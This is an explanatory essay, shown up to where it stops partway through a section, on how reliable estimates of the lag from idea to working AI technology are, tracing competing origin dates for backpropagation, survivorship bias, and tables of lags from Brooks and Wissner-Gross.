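# Dating AI breakthroughs and counting only the successes: how reliable are estimates of the lag from idea to working technology?

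## What is a lag estimate, and what is it used to argue?

A lag estimate is a figure for how long an idea takes to become working technology. It counts the years from the origin date, which is the year someone chooses as the start of the idea, to the maturity date, which is the year they choose as the point when it became working, used technology. Health researchers calculate lags for medical discoveries. In artificial intelligence, lag estimates are used mainly for forecasting. Many of the ideas behind today's AI systems are decades old, and some writers infer that the next ones will need decades too. On that view, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, is a long way off.

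An example from robotics shows how a lag estimate is made. A robot that maps a building as it moves gradually loses track of its own position. If it recognises a place it has already visited, it can correct its position and everything it recorded in between. Two groups presented this idea at the same conference in March 1985. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of the inventors, writes in a 2025 post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, that the idea took thirty years to start becoming practical. That estimate uses an origin date of 1985 and a maturity date of about 2015. But Brooks also writes that the technique is only now driving new applications every day, and a maturity date of 2025 would give a lag of forty years. He uses the estimate to argue that if deployment takes this long, research needs steady funding for decades.

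Arguments about AI lags often involve the same few technologies. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, which loosely imitate brain cells. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and the network learns when a training procedure changes these weights. The usual procedure, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and shifts every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller. The transformer, which dates from 2017, is a neural network design in which each word of a text can draw directly on the other words around it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very large transformers trained to predict text. Expert systems,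 which come from a different line of work, are programs that apply if-then rules to new cases. Their makers wrote the rules by interviewing human specialists and recording what they knew.

### The premises

Stripped down, the lag argument for long timelines has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past AI ideas took decades to mature.
2. Transformative AI needs at least one idea that has not matured.
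3. So transformative AI is decades away.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if the missing idea is recent and takes about as long to mature as the old ones did. An idea with origin date O and lag L matures in the year O + L, so the wait from the present year N is O + L − N. With a lag of thirty years, a missing idea first stated in 2030 matures in 2060, while one stated in 2000 and little read since matures in 2030. Both cases satisfy the argument's two premises, but only the first supports its conclusion. Scott Alexander disputes the same step in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, arguing that even if AI does need a new paradigm, it does not follow that the paradigm is far off.

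Support for the second premise comes mostly from lists of things that current systems do badly. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, names six: planning tasks that contain other tasks, learning continually after training ends, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalising to unfamiliar problems, and reliability. (Bouchard defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as a human does. This differs from transformative AI, though most writers expect AGI to bring it about.) Bouchard held that LLMs had made no progress on any of the six. Readers quickly disputed this, and one pointed out that OpenAI's o3 model had reached human level on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that tests generalisation from a few examples. The objection weakens the claim of no progress more than the premise, since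 a partly solved problem can still be an obstacle.

Expert opinion at the time tended to support Bouchard. In a 2025 survey cited in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling (building larger versions of existing systems) would lead to AGI. But the lag argument depends on how old the missing idea is, and an expert can believe that something is missing without having a view on its age. Bouchard's own conclusion from the six problems, which was more cautious than the lag argument, was that AGI looked very unlikely within five to ten years and that beyond that nobody could tell whether it was 30 years away or 120.

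### Brooks's four time scales

The fullest recent version of the argument is the essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 1 August 2026). Brooks argues that people make wildly wrong predictions because they jump between processes that run at very different speeds.

The first process is research, in which a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and much longer if there are many false starts or one step takes decades to solve. A rush of work often follows, with major new tweaks every six months or so. Anyone who starts paying attention during that rush will misjudge how long it all took.

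The second process is hype, for which Brooks gives no figure. He cites advertising for AI agents, which went from nothing in mid-2025 to covering San Francisco's buses a year later. His older examples include expert systems, which were supposed to "let companies lay off their workers".

Deployment at scale comes third. Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, even though it costs nothing to copy, because some businesses wait to see how others fare and some do not want to change how they work. Hardware takes longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich in 1987. Thirty-nine years later Waymo, the leading American operator, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he considers tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

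The last stage is the reshaping of an economy. Brooks's examples include domesticated animals, sailing ships, electrification, air travel and the shipping container, and he says each took over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale.

Brooks does not add these figures up, but if the stages follow one another, the minimum from research idea to reshaped economy is 10 + 20 + 50, or eighty years. The fourth scale also makes his case stronger than the lag argument alone, because it does not depend on a missing idea. Even if LLMs need no further breakthrough, on Brooks's account they would still need about fifty years of deployment before the economy looked different, so someone who rejects the second premise still has to answer this part of his case.

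These round figures are less reliable than they look, first because they depend on which dates are chosen. The only research idea that Brooks follows from start to finish is the neural network, which he says was "sixty years in the research making". His paragraph opens in 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts published the first computational models of neurons. By 1960, after a series of other models, one type had become dominant, in work he credits to Widrow. In 2012 deep networks, those with many layers, overtook other methods of labelling images, and "another decade on" came today's LLMs. Counting from 1960 to 2022 gives 62 years, which fits his figure of sixty. Counting from 1943, where his paragraph begins, gives 79, which is 17 years longer. There is a case for 1960, since the units of that year are recognisably the ones in today's networks, but Brooks does not make it.

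His software example is loose in the same way. Work on Unix, an operating system, began at Bell Labs in 1969. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. The lag is 21 years if counted from Linux, which is close to his twenty, but 43 years if counted from Unix.

A reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years now instead of the earlier twenty to fifty. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that everyone in his examples had made it too. His warning about this common mistake is fair, but it doesn't measure whether the lags have changed, which was the reader's question.

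### The age of backpropagation

Nine years before Brooks's essay, the writer and programmer James Somers drew a gloomy conclusion from a similar observation. In *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he argued that nearly everything people called AI was deep learning, and that deep learning was backpropagation, an idea "more than 30 years old". He counted from 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed that backpropagation could train networks with more than two or three layers. Computers did not become fast enough to make good on the discovery until 2012, 26 years later. Somers suggested that AI might not be at the start of a revolution: "Maybe we're at the end of one." If researchers had already gotten nearly everything they could out of backpropagation, progress might plateau.

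Somers had reason for doubt, because one program of the day could caption a picture of doughnuts correctly but captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth "The boy is holding a baseball bat." He suggested looking for the next big thing in research that resembled backpropagation in the 1980s, "smart people plugging away on ideas that don't really work yet". He visited one such group at MIT, where the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum hoped that his students' work might one day succeed as backpropagation had, "but it might take another couple decades". Somers's 2017 article therefore contains both the premise that the old idea took decades to work and the premise that work on the next one has barely begun.

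The plateau did not come, as the transformer appeared in the same year as the article and ChatGPT followed five years later. On 20 November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of code, and two organisations specialising in computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) noted that some people were by then wondering whether superintelligence had begun.

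Backpropagation, meanwhile, remained the dominant way to train neural networks. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) says it has been dominant for more than three decades, and *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) still describes it that way, for language as well as images. Both papers are about alternatives to backpropagation, so there was no motive to exaggerate its dominance.

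Somers only floated his prediction, so it would be unfair to hold him to it. But his inference from age was poor, because we can infer little about how much more a technique can achieve from the fact that it is thirty years old. The other half of his argument is harder to judge. Someone who believes in long lags can treat everything since 2017 as the late results of old ideas and keep the same conclusion about the next one, and Tenenbaum's couple of decades do not end until 2037.

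### Which dates, and which ideas?

In 2017, Hinton was arranging the units of a network into groups that he called capsules. They had not yet dramatically improved the results, but that did not trouble him. In the terms of lag estimates, capsules were then a pending idea, one that people are still working on and that has not matured. As Somers pointed out, Hinton had been in the same position with backpropagation for nearly thirty years, which was a reason to be patient with capsules. But articles about the history of AI seldom mention ideas that looked unpromising for thirty years and stayed that way, and without those ideas nobody can tell whether Hinton's patience was a good bet.

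This problem is called survivorship bias, the error that arises when a sample contains only the cases that succeeded. For example, the average past return of all the investment funds open today is too high because it leaves out the funds that closed, often after doing badly. Any average of lags has this bias, because a lag can't be calculated without a maturity date. An abandoned idea, or dead end, never gets one, so it is left out of the average rather than counted as a very long lag.

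Brooks acknowledges failures but leaves them out of his numbers. He mentions false starts, recalls that people declared neural networks dead many times, and notes that every company formed to commercialise Hyperloop, a proposed high-speed transport system, has shut down. He also thinks there is far too much hype for each technology that turns out to be extraordinary. But every item on his list of things that took over fifty years to reshape the economy did eventually reshape it.

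An exchange from October 2025 shows how much two people's views of lag can differ when each picks a favourite case. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Part of the reasoning was a claim about lag, that even if someone soon found the right successor to LLMs, it was extremely unlikely to get from conception to working AGI in seven years. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied with the example of LLMs themselves. In 2018 they amounted to a paper or two that almost nobody took seriously. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, and LLMs could pass doctoral qualifying exams. Byrnes wrote that anyone who had forecast this in 2018 would have sounded absurd.

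Bouchard replied that seven years had still not produced AGI. Even people who expected LLMs to get there thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen from the first proof of concept. Byrnes, who also does not believe that LLMs lead to AGI, said he was only showing that seven years was a reasonable guess, and suggested starting from something like even odds. He asked what the other side's confidence was based on. Bouchard conceded that it was "just an intuition from observing progress in AI", and added that whether progress looks fast or slow depends on the start date, end date and examples chosen. Bouchard's dates for the invention of backpropagation (1970) and the image-recognition breakthrough (2011) give a lag of 41 years. Somers had dated the same technology from 1986 to 2012, a lag of 26 years.

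The history of one field has produced lag estimates of 7, 26, 41 and 60 years, each used to support a view about how soon the next idea could arrive. Before using any of them in a forecast, we need to know which years count as an idea's origin and maturity, who chose those years, and which ideas were in the sample, since ideas that came to nothing have no lag to measure.

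## When was backpropagation invented?

James Somers counted the age of backpropagation from 1986, and Yarrow Bouchard counted it from 1970. Both years mark real events in its history, and other writers have picked 1960, 1974 and 1982. Choosing between these years requires some understanding of how the algorithm works, because everyone with a claim to inventing it had some of its parts but not all.

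### What the algorithm does

The smallest network that shows the idea is a chain with two weights. It multiplies an input of 1 by the first weight, 0.5, to get an intermediate value, and multiplies that value by the second weight, 2, to get the output:

- intermediate value: h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- output: y = 2 × 0.5 = 1

Suppose the right answer, called the target, is 0, so the network is off by 1. Training needs a single number, called the loss, to measure how bad that is. A common choice is half the squared error, which here is ½ × 1² = 0.5.

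To reduce the loss, we need to know how fast it changes as each weight changes. This rate is the gradient for that weight. Backpropagation finds the gradients by starting at the loss and working back towards the input:

1. The loss changes with the output at a rate of y − 0 = 1.
2. The output changes with the second weight at a rate of h = 0.5, so the gradient for the second weight is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
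3. The output changes with the intermediate value at a rate of 2, the size of the second weight. So the loss changes with the intermediate value at a rate of 1 × 2 = 2.
4. The intermediate value changes with the first weight at a rate of 1, the size of the input. So the gradient for the first weight is 2 × 1 = 2.

Each multiplication applies the chain rule of calculus. When one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, the rates of change multiply. The training procedure then moves each weight slightly against its gradient. Subtracting a tenth of each gradient gives weights of 0.3 and 1.95, which lowers the output to 0.585 and the loss to about 0.17. Repeating this many times is called gradient descent.

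The chain rule is old, and on its own it doesn't make training practical. Working backward saves computation because results can be reused. Step 1 produced a number that was used for both weights, and the number from step 3 would be used for every weight further back, however many there were. The alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the whole network again, measure the change in the loss, and repeat this for every other weight. With n weights, that takes n + 1 runs. NETtalk, a network of the mid-1980s that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights, so adjusting them all once would have taken 18,630 runs. Andreas Griewank, in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012), quotes a 1982 observation by Phil Wolfe, a specialist in optimisation, that computing a function and its gradient together usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function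 alone, regardless of the number of variables.

Applying the chain rule separately to every route through a network is no better. A network with five hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), each with ten units that only add up what reaches them, has 100,000 routes from one input to one output. The backward pass covers them all with 420 multiplications, because it finishes the calculation for each layer before moving back to the previous one.

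The method also needs units whose output changes smoothly. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, point out that the networks Bernard Widrow built in the 1960s used units that were either fully on or fully off. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the training procedure no direction in which to adjust the weights.

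### What each candidate had

Control engineers had most of the mathematics of backpropagation by the early 1960s. They wanted to choose a series of settings, such as a rocket's steering at each moment of its flight, that would give the best outcome. Each moment corresponds to a layer in a neural network and each setting to a weight. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 calculated how the settings affected the outcome by passing rates of change back from the end of the process to its start. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived the same formulas from the chain rule alone, as papers on neural networks usually do.

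*Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that if all the training examples go into one large network with one output per example, training it is a standard problem in optimal control. Dreyfus argued that neural network researchers had rediscovered the Kelley-Bryson formulas. He had his own work to defend, but Yann LeCun, one of the rediscoverers, had already conceded in 1988 that control engineers used the method long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

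But the engineers of the 1960s were not thinking about neural networks, and their method was less general than the later one. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber notes that they passed information only from each stage to the one before it. They did not explicitly address links that skip stages, or the computation a program can save when most possible links are missing. He adds that these refinements may have seemed obvious to them.

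In 1962 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron, described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" for training a hidden layer. He had no general way to calculate how much each hidden unit had contributed to an error, so he relied on rules of thumb. Someone who dated backpropagation by its name would choose 1962, but Rosenblatt's procedure was a different algorithm.

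The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa arrived at the method while studying rounding errors. A computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits, so every step of a long calculation adds a small error, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each error affects the final result. Mathematically, this is the same as asking how much each weight affects the loss, and he too worked backwards from the result. By Linnainmaa's own account, reported by Griewank, he thought of the method in a Copenhagen park in 1970. His master's thesis that year described the method for any network of steps, including sparse ones, and provided computer code.

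The thesis was in Finnish and did not mention neural networks. Linnainmaa published some of the results in English in 1976, but he did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients. Griewank reports that there was little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. By then Griewank had reinvented the method, in the summer of 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed in about as many operations as the function itself.

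Even the claim that Linnainmaa was first depends on whether one goes by discovery or publication. Griewank writes that a chemical engineering researcher named Ostrowski discovered and used the method about five years before Linnainmaa did, which would be around 1965. Ostrowski's paper came out in 1971, after Linnainmaa had published.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, brought the efficient backward pass to neural networks. Widrow and Lehr date his algorithm to 1971 and its first publication to his 1974 thesis, while Werbos (1988) dates his own formulation to the years between 1968 and 1974. He has described a miserable struggle to get it accepted. His thesis committee, which included Yu-Chi Ho, doubted it would work. Ho and Bryson had written a 1969 control theory textbook that some people later named as the origin of backpropagation. Werbos took the idea to Marvin Minsky at MIT,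 co-author of a well-known critique of perceptrons, who turned him away. When Werbos wrote up a simpler version, the committee agreed it would work but found it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He eventually used the method to fit a political scientist's model of nationalism, and his thesis contained only a preliminary discussion of neural networks.

Most of this account comes from Werbos, who gave it years later and had the most to gain from it. Minsky partly confirmed it in an interview published in 1991. While answering a question about research funding, he brought up an old version of backpropagation unprompted, though he needed help remembering whose it was. He said he knew that Werbos had thought of the idea and that he had not considered it practical. Werbos is therefore not the only source for the claim that someone had proposed backpropagation for neural networks by the early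 1970s.

Werbos connected backpropagation to neural networks in a paper for a 1981 conference, published in 1982. In his 2014 chronology, Schmidhuber dates this to 1981 and calls it the first application of efficient backpropagation to neural networks that he knows of. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), he says Werbos proposed the application in 1982. "Proposed" seems more accurate, since Werbos was then trying and failing to get funding for a project that would apply his method to neural networks.

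Several people then rediscovered the algorithm within a few years. David Parker did so in 1982 and published a report at MIT in 1985, the same year LeCun published a similar method in France. The psychologist David Rumelhart found it in 1982 while trying to extend a training rule for single-layer networks to networks with more layers. He told Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that it wouldn't work, partly because training would stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights improves the network even though much better settings exist. Hinton returned to it only after spending more than a year trying to get a rival method to work well.

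Rumelhart had known the algorithm for about four years when *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) appeared in *Nature*. The paper also showed that networks trained this way develop useful features of their own in their hidden layers, which simpler methods such as the perceptron's could not do. Its short reference list includes LeCun's 1985 paper but nothing by Linnainmaa or Werbos.

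### The argument over credit

Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa. He argues that today's standard neural network software uses the 1970 method, and he describes the 1986 paper as an experimental analysis of a known method. He also complains that several authors who republished backpropagation in the 1980s failed to cite earlier work, even in later surveys. Some readers will discount his emphasis because he has his own priority claims in the field, and the same history gives his research group a large part in later developments. But Griewank, who came to the subject from numerical optimisation, examined Linnainmaa's work in detail and found the method there. Schmidhuber also credits the 1986 paper with contributing significantly to the method's popularity in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

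Rumelhart's group does not claim to have invented backpropagation first. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reports that Hinton confirmed in a 2018 interview that many people had invented it independently before 1986. Rumelhart said he had not heard of Werbos until well after the group published. He conceded that the group could have searched the literature better, but thought its contribution was seeing what the method could do and then doing it.

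The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is who was first, and the other is whose version other people learned from. Linnainmaa was first with the general method, but almost no one learned it from him, since neural network researchers hardly cited his thesis before the 2010s. People learned it from the later version by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams.

Werbos was the first to propose backpropagation for neural networks. Some people also credit him as the source of the later work, but that is harder to establish. He believes that his idea spread by word of mouth, and remembers a stranger at a party telling him about "continuous feedback", which could calculate all the derivatives of a complicated system in a single pass. The idea may well have spread this way, but there is little sign that it reached the people who made it famous, and Rumelhart firmly denied that it did.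 According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker found it.

Widrow and Lehr's account is useful because they wrote it only four years after the *Nature* paper, and because Widrow had spent part of the 1960s trying to train networks with several adjustable layers before giving up, so he knew what the field had been missing. Their account goes from Werbos to Parker to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who "finally succeeded in making it widely known", largely because they presented it so clearly. Widrow and Lehr mention control theory in a footnote and leave Linnainmaa out of the sequence. They also describe another reinvention in 1988, when David Andes, at a US Navy weapons centre, replaced the on-off units in one of Widrow's algorithms with smooth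 ones. Widrow and his students then realised that the result was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation.

### Three dating rules

A lag estimate requires an origin year, but it doesn't have to settle who deserves credit for the idea. Choosing that year requires a dating rule, which is a stated criterion for the origin date, and the history of backpropagation suggests three such rules.

| Dating rule | Year | Event | Other years with a case |
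|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 1970 | Linnainmaa's thesis | 1960, about 1965 |
| First use on the problem | 1981 | Werbos's conference paper | 1971, 1974, 1982, 1985 |
| First persuasive demonstration | 1986 | The *Nature* paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 2010 |

The last column is there because each rule contains a word that someone has to interpret. In the first-statement rule, that word is "statement", and the date depends on what is being stated. If the idea is any backward calculation of gradients through a series of stages, the date is 1960. If it has to be the general and efficient method, the date is 1970, or about 1965 if Ostrowski's unpublished work counts. In a footnote, Widrow and Lehr say the idea of passing errors back through a system existed in the calculus of variations centuries before Werbos. Schmidhuber's 2013 chronology, in *My First Deep Learning System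 of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, lists backpropagation under "1970 ± a Decade or so", which seems about right.

The date of backpropagation's first use depends on the problem and on what counts as use. It is 1981 if the problem is training neural networks and a proposal counts as use. Engineers were using a version of the method to optimise flight paths twenty years earlier. If use means running the algorithm on a neural network and publishing the results, the date moves to the mid-1980s.

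The 1986 results persuaded most people who already worked on neural networks, but not Minsky and his co-author Seymour Papert. In one of the experiments, Rumelhart's group trained a tiny network to tell whether the number of ones among four inputs was odd or even. Training took 2,825 passes through the sixteen possible inputs, or 45,200 trials in all. In 1988 Minsky and Papert asked whether this was a good result or a bad one, and suspected that the method would break down on larger problems.

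Schmidhuber, from a very different position, also thinks full acceptance came late. By his account, many people believed until 2010 that a network with many layers had to be trained first without labelled examples. That year his group trained such networks with plain backpropagation on graphics chips and set a record at recognising handwritten digits. He has an obvious interest in that date. But if the origin is dated to the first persuasive demonstration for deep networks, and that came in 2010, the lag to the maturity date of 2011 or 2012 that other writers use is only one or two years.

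### Does an idea have one date?

These years need not include a single true one that better historical work would reveal. Thomas Kuhn made this argument about scientific discoveries in *Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery* (1962), using oxygen as his main example. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas that comes off heated mercury oxide and took it for nitrous oxide. The next year he decided that it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning things gave off. Carl Scheele had prepared the gas earlier but published later. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the main components of air, but he also believed that it contained a "principle of acidity", which chemists continued to believe in until after 1810.

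Kuhn argued that discovering something involves finding out both that it exists and what it is, which can take several people several years. Oxygen was discovered between 1774 and about 1777, and any exact date within that period is arbitrary.

Backpropagation looks like a similar case. Linnainmaa had the calculation but didn't know that it would train neural networks. Rosenblatt wanted a calculation that could do this but didn't have one. Werbos had the calculation and knew its use, but couldn't get others to consider it. The main difference is that the candidate dates for backpropagation run from 1960 to 1986, while Kuhn's arbitrary choice is among three or four years, which would hardly matter to an estimate measured in decades.

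Chemists' concept of oxygen changed while they were discovering it, but we can define backpropagation exactly today and look for the earliest document that fits the definition. If we define it as an efficient backward calculation of gradients through any network of steps, the earliest known publication is Linnainmaa's thesis, and that answer isn't arbitrary. But writers who argue from the age of backpropagation are interested in how long it took to get from an idea about neural networks to neural networks that worked. The exact definition gives a firm date for a piece of numerical analysis, but it doesn't settle whether that is the same idea.

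Kuhn also made an exception for discoveries that theory had predicted, such as the neutrino. These are easy to date because physicists knew what they were looking for and recognised it when they found it. Backpropagation partly fits this exception. Neural network researchers in the 1960s knew they lacked a way to train hidden layers. If one of them had found one and told the others, there would be little dispute about the date. But the people who first found the calculation were working on other problems and had no reason to tell neural network researchers.

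Backpropagation is an extreme case of independent multiple discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that such discovery is "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one", and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Besides the inventors already mentioned, Griewank lists Bernt Speelpenning, who reached the method in 1980 through work on compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer to run.

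Independent discoveries that come close together suggest that something had recently made them easier. Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart all arrived at backpropagation between 1982 and 1985. Schmidhuber points out that computing became about a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. Papert did not think that was the reason. He said the experiments of 1986 were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s, but nobody was looking and nobody would have paid much for the work. On either explanation, the cluster is evidence of when the neural network field was ready for backpropagation, ten or twenty years after the mathematics was available.

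Multiple discovery does not always make the date uncertain. Loop closing, the robot mapping technique from the previous section, also had two sets of inventors. As Brooks tells it, he and his friends Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond, from Toulouse, were surprised by each other's papers at the 1985 conference. Brooks's version used vision and had not been tested in experiments, while the Toulouse version used sonar and had. Both were poor at working out the geometry once the robot recognised a place, and Brooks says his was much worse. The following year Randall Smith and Peter Cheeseman criticised them for this and published a paper that made the idea, in Brooks's word, "practical-ish".

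The first-statement rule dates loop closing to March 1985, whichever team gets the credit. The first-use rule gives the same month, because of the experiments in Toulouse. The first persuasive demonstration could be the 1986 paper. So the three rules differ by about a year, compared with sixteen years for backpropagation. The inventors of loop closing were working on the same problem and went to the same conference, so they would almost certainly have come across each other. The inventors of backpropagation were scattered across control engineering, numerical analysis, political forecasting and psychology. Ideas that cross between fields are hard to date, and a method as general as backpropagation was likely to cross between them.

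### Fixing the rule in advance

A defender of lag estimates could accept all of this and reply that an origin date can be useful without being the only correct one. We could count people's ages from conception, but everyone counts from birth, so ages are comparable. Lags should be comparable too if a researcher chooses a dating rule before looking at any cases and applies it to all of them.

This reply is sound but incomplete. A rule fixed in advance stops people from using 1970 when they want a long lag and 1986 when they want a short one. A careful researcher can deal with the ambiguous words by writing a longer rule, such as "the first publication to propose an efficient backward calculation of gradients for training a neural network with hidden layers". That rule is clumsy, but two people who applied it separately would probably choose dates within a few years of each other.

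Even when applied consistently, the first-statement rule will tend to give the most successful ideas the earliest origins and the longest lags, partly because historians search much harder for the roots of a famous algorithm than for those of one that nobody uses. A date of first statement is the earliest found so far, so further research can move it back but hardly ever forward. In 1989 Robert Hecht-Nielsen cited Bryson and Ho's 1969 textbook and Werbos's 1974 thesis as the two earliest known instances of backpropagation. He guessed in 1991 that nobody had yet found the earliest version, and Schmidhuber's 2014 list started in 1960.

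The 1986 date has been more stable because a demonstration that persuades a field is hard to overlook. But dating ideas by when they persuaded a field excludes failures from the start, since an idea that persuades no one has no such date.

The rules also differ in what a forecaster could have known at the time. In the spring of 1975 Werbos lent a copy of his thesis to Laveen Kanal, an expert on pattern recognition, and it soon disappeared under other papers on Kanal's desk. Kanal later wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title had mentioned training multilayer neural networks. If someone had asked him that year whether a method for training such networks existed, he would probably have said no, although by the first-statement rule the method was already five years old.

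## How much does a measured lag change when its dates change?

Backpropagation needs a maturity date as well as an origin date before it has a lag, and there are at least three to choose from. In 1996 banks began to read cheques with a neural network system that Yann LeCun's group had developed at Bell Labs. In 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with an error rate of about 15% against 26% for the runner-up. ChatGPT followed in 2022. Combining these three years with four origin dates gives twelve lags, in years:

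| Origin date | 1996: cheque reading | 2012: ImageNet | 2022: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960: Kelley's formulas | 36 | 52 | 62 |
| 1970: Linnainmaa's thesis | 26 | 42 | 52 |
| 1974: Werbos's thesis | 22 | 38 | 48 |
| 1986: the *Nature* paper | 10 | 26 | 36 |

The lag is anywhere from 10 to 62 years, depending on the dates chosen. Moving the origin date from 1986 back to 1960 adds 26 years, and moving the maturity date from 1996 to 2022 adds another 26. Rival inventors have argued about the origin date for decades, but hardly anyone argues about the maturity date, even though it changes the lag just as much here.

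People can also agree on a lag by accident. Counting from Linnainmaa to the cheque readers gives 26 years, and so does counting from the *Nature* paper to ImageNet, although the two counts use different dates for both the idea and the working technology.

None of the three maturity dates is ideal. Cheque reading was a commercial use, but it was one narrow task, and most AI researchers still preferred other methods. The 2012 result changed their minds, but it was a competition win rather than practical use. ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public, but it also needed the transformer, training on human feedback and far bigger computers. A lag measured from backpropagation to 2022 therefore includes the time people spent developing those as well.

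The 1960 origin has a similar problem at the other end, since the 62-year lag starts with a method for steering rockets and ends with a chatbot. If we want to know how long a field takes to make something useful out of an idea it has recognised, 1986 is the better start. Even from 1986, the lag is either 10 years to commercial use or 26 to general acceptance.

### Six breakthroughs

Backpropagation may be unusually hard to date, and an average over several technologies would be more reliable if the errors cancelled out. The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross calculated such an average in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge. For each of six much-publicised advances, he gave the age of the main algorithm and the age of the main dataset, the collection of material that the system learned from or consulted.

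| Advance | Algorithm | Lag | Dataset | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model (1984) | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts (1991) | 3 |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout (1983) | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games (1991) | 6 |
| 2005: Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical machine translation (1988) | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and word pieces from web and news pages (2005) | 0 |
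| 2011: Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts (1991) | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites (2010) | 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level | Convolutional neural network (1989) | 25 | ImageNet (2010) | 4 |
| 2015: DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning (1992) | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games (2013) | 2 |
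| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

On average, the algorithm was eighteen years old at the time of the breakthrough and the dataset was less than three years old. Wissner-Gross took this as a sign that data had been holding AI back.

His arithmetic is correct, and four of the six algorithms were central to their systems. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a hidden sequence of states, such as the sounds in a word, and looks for the sequence most likely to have produced the recording. Statistical machine translation learns from translated texts which words and phrases tend to correspond. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across an image. Q-learning estimates, by trial and error, how much future reward each possible action will bring.

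The chess row is more doubtful. Deep Blue used NegaScout, a refinement of an older method called alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta stops examining a line of play once it finds that a better alternative exists. NegaScout saves more time by treating the first move it examines as the best and checking the rest more quickly. But Deep Blue's custom chips mattered at least as much, because they let it examine about 200 million positions a second. The grandmaster games played a small part, mainly by guiding Deep Blue in the opening after its prepared moves ran out.

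IBM's Watson combined more than 100 techniques for analysing questions, finding possible answers and scoring them, and no single one dominated. Mixture of experts, a way to train several specialised models along with another that decides how far to rely on each, was one of two inspirations for the step that ranked the answers. IBM's team spent many months trying published algorithms, with little success, before settling on a new overall design in late 2007. An early version took two hours to answer a question on one processor, so the team spread the work over 2,500 cores to get an answer in a few seconds. Dating Watson from mixture of experts in 1991 gives a lag of twenty years, but that figure reflects very little of this work.

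### Did speech recognition reach human level in 1994?

The speech row is wrong in a different way, because the breakthrough had not happened. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the best machine results with those of human listeners on six collections of recordings. On spontaneous telephone conversations, a leading system got 43% of the words wrong and human transcribers got 4% wrong.

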